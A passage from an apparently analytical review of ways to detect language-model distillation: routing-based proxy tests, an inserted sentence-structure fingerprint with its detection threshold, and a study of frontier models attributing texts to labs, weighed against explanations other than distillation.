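| Maths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Science | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Puzzles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The reported accuracies are 94% for the first version and 88% for the style classifier. These are averages over the four subjects, so the single maths pair counts as much as all four code pairs together. Counting every pair equally gives 89% and 78%, a difference of one pair. The text-only version got all nine pairs right, which would happen by chance about once in 500 tries if the pairs were independent. It is probably detecting something real, but nine pairs are too few to show that it is better than the style classifier.

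The test also gives no false-alarm rate, because one student in every pair had learned from R1 and the method only had to choose the closer one. A real investigator usually has a single suspect and needs to know how close to R1 a model must be to suggest distillation. All the distilled students had the same teacher, so the test doesn't show whether a student of another reasoning model would look just as close to R1.

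Another result makes the specialised-expert explanation less convincing. Routing differed only modestly on prompts about maths and code, even for students trained on those subjects, but much more on general instructions. If the students had inherited R1's way of dividing up subjects, the maths and code prompts should have revealed it. Li and colleagues suggest that distillation mainly changes how a model processes instructions. Lasy and colleagues also found that experts in ordinary models often cover many unrelated subjects.

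The proxies may also have learned very little. The appendix gives a batch size of 256 for all distillation runs. If that includes the proxies, 280 prompts make two batches, and three passes through them give each proxy at most six updates. Each proxy would then keep most of Moonlight's original routing.

Even if the method identifies students perfectly, the routing it measures belongs to the proxy. R1 has 256 experts and uses eight at a time, while Moonlight has 64 and uses six. Nothing links a particular expert in Moonlight to one in R1, so the proxy's routing can't show which of R1's experts ran. It can't even show that the hidden model has experts, because Shadow-MoE would produce a routing pattern for a model without any. The text-only version is best understood as an indirect way of comparing two models' answers. It provides evidence of a teacher, as intended, but not of the teacher's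 components.

### A fingerprint in the structure of a sentence

An owner who wants to detect students can put a fingerprint into a model's ordinary answers instead of relying on its natural habits. PROSE, the method in *The Shape of Ownership*, trains a model to end its answers on one subject with sentences that have certain structures of meaning. One structure for maths links a calculation to a result and a number, as in "The result comes to 42 after the values are added." Many sentences with different words have the same structure.

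The researchers trained each model on 500 answers with the chosen structures and 500 ordinary ones. To test a suspect, they ask 100 new maths questions and count how many final sentences have one of the structures. Three unmarked models had none in 100 answers each, which makes a true rate above 2.95% unlikely. The threshold allows for this rate and for chance variation, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%:

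100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1000) ≈ 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.5

A suspect therefore needs at least 22 matches. The marked version of Qwen2.5-3B produced 98 matches on maths questions and none on 500 questions from five other benchmarks.

To test distillation, the researchers trained students on 1,000 of the marked model's answers and varied how many were about maths:

| Share of maths questions | Matches out of 100 |
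| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 57 |
| 10% | 78 |
| 20% | 82 |
| 40% | 89 |
| 60% | 92 |
| 80% | 93 |

The test easily detected distillation in a student that had seen just fifty of the teacher's maths answers, but found no trace of it in a student that had seen none. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't distilled, since its developer may have asked the teacher only about other subjects.

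Five other inserted fingerprints did not transfer to the student at any of these proportions. This isn't surprising for most of them, because they depend on secret prompts or special conversations that the distillation data didn't include. The fifth, a watermark on maths text, came closest to detection with 80% maths questions, so it might have transferred with more data.

The false-alarm rate is less certain for other subjects. On medical questions, the unmarked models matched 6 to 10 times out of 100. By the same calculation, 10 matches would require a threshold of about 35 instead of 22, although the marked models would still have exceeded it easily.

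The distillation tests also used only Qwen2.5-3B and included no student with a different architecture. The fingerprint would probably still transfer, because a student can learn to write such sentences whatever its architecture. For the same reason, finding the fingerprint in a student wouldn't help to identify the student's architecture.

### Open models that read like Claude or GPT

Outsiders usually have to look for natural traces, and some recent models seem to have strong ones. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 labs. They gave each text to five leading models and asked which model had written it, without providing a list of candidates.

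Three of the five, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight labs, they were right 35%, 20% and 12% of the time, respectively. All three attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

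Because of such mistakes, Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI. Those figures depend on the mix of models in the collection, but they show that high accuracy on the big labs' own texts can be misleading. A reseller that advertised Claude and served Kimi K3 would probably pass this kind of test.

The mistakes are most informative where a detector recognised a lab's earlier models. Fable 5.2 did so for Moonshot and Alibaba:

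| Model | Released | Texts attributed to the right lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 80% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 89% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | September 2026 | 0% |

Either these labs' writing changed abruptly, or Fable 5.2 guesses a famous lab when a text comes from a model newer than its training data. The detectors' explanations suggest such guessing is common. For most texts from open-weight models that they attributed to Claude, they mentioned few of the traits that set Claude apart. The exceptions were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose texts all three detectors found to have the same dry wit as Claude's.

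To check this without relying on a language model's judgement, Desai and colleagues compared how often each model used 150 common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. They put these measurements on a common scale and took the average difference as the distance between two models. Two halves of one model's texts are about 0.2 apart. The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models, apart from Qwen3.8 27B, were between 0.21 and 0.24 from the nearest Claude, GPT or Gemini model, while these labs' earlier models were at least 0.27 away. The closer a model's style was to Claude's relative to GPT's, the more often detectors tended to take it for Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the resemblance is real and that guessing isn't the main cause of the detectors' mistakes.

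### Distillation and other explanations

In September 2026, US agencies accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and accused Alibaba and MiniMax of distilling Claude models and GPT-5. Distillation would explain the resemblance well, but several other things might too.

A general change in style could explain some of the resemblance, because recent models from several labs write densely, packing more information into fewer words. Desai and colleagues removed the part of each stylistic feature that they could predict from six measures of density. After this adjustment, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models to a GPT model, in all three kinds of writing. However, Kimi K3's shift towards Claude shrank to 48% of its original size, so density seems to account for about half of that shift but almost none of the shift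 towards GPT.

Shared web data is harder to rule out. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that about 31% of good-quality web text from August 2026 was AI-generated. A lab that trained on recent web pages would absorb some of Claude's and GPT's style without querying either model. But shared web data alone doesn't easily explain why Kimi K3 moved towards Claude while Qwen3.8 moved towards GPT, since both labs can collect much the same pages. It also doesn't explain why Kimi changed so much between April and July, unless Moonshot also changed how it selected its data.

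A developer could also imitate Claude without training on its answers, for example by rewarding a model for prose that human raters prefer, if the raters like Claude's style. Desai and colleagues didn't test this, and their stylistic measurements can't distinguish it from distillation, because both would make the model's writing more like Claude's.

The timing fits distillation. Anthropic says that Moonshot ran a campaign to collect Claude's answers between May and July 2026, and Kimi K3 came out in July. Zhipu's alleged campaign ran in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out in August. But Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, using more exchanges than any other lab, yet Fable 5.2 attributed 89% of Qwen3.6 27B's texts to Alibaba. If the accusation is right, a lab can distil a model on a large scale without picking up much of its prose style, perhaps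 because it mainly asks for something other than prose, such as code.

The evidence makes distillation the most likely explanation for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but the writing alone wouldn't prove it. Records of who queried Claude, when and how often would be better evidence, and providers use such records to detect distillation. A controlled comparison would be better still. Someone could train copies of one base model on recent web text, on Claude's answers, and on rewards for prose that people prefer, then measure how closely each copy resembled Claude.

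None of these explanations requires Kimi K3 to have the same architecture as Claude. Kimi K3's weights are public, so anyone can look up its design, but its prose is no evidence that Claude has the same layers or experts. Researchers could look for behavioural traces of architecture in language models by distilling several teachers into students with several architectures, then checking which traces depend on the student's architecture regardless of its teacher. The experiment by Rawat and colleagues already combines three teachers with four students, but their score subtracts the reference model's predictions, which removes most of what the student's own architecture contributed. Reanalysing the same students without that subtraction could be a start, although each architecture would also need several sets of starting weights to separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of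 the starting weights.
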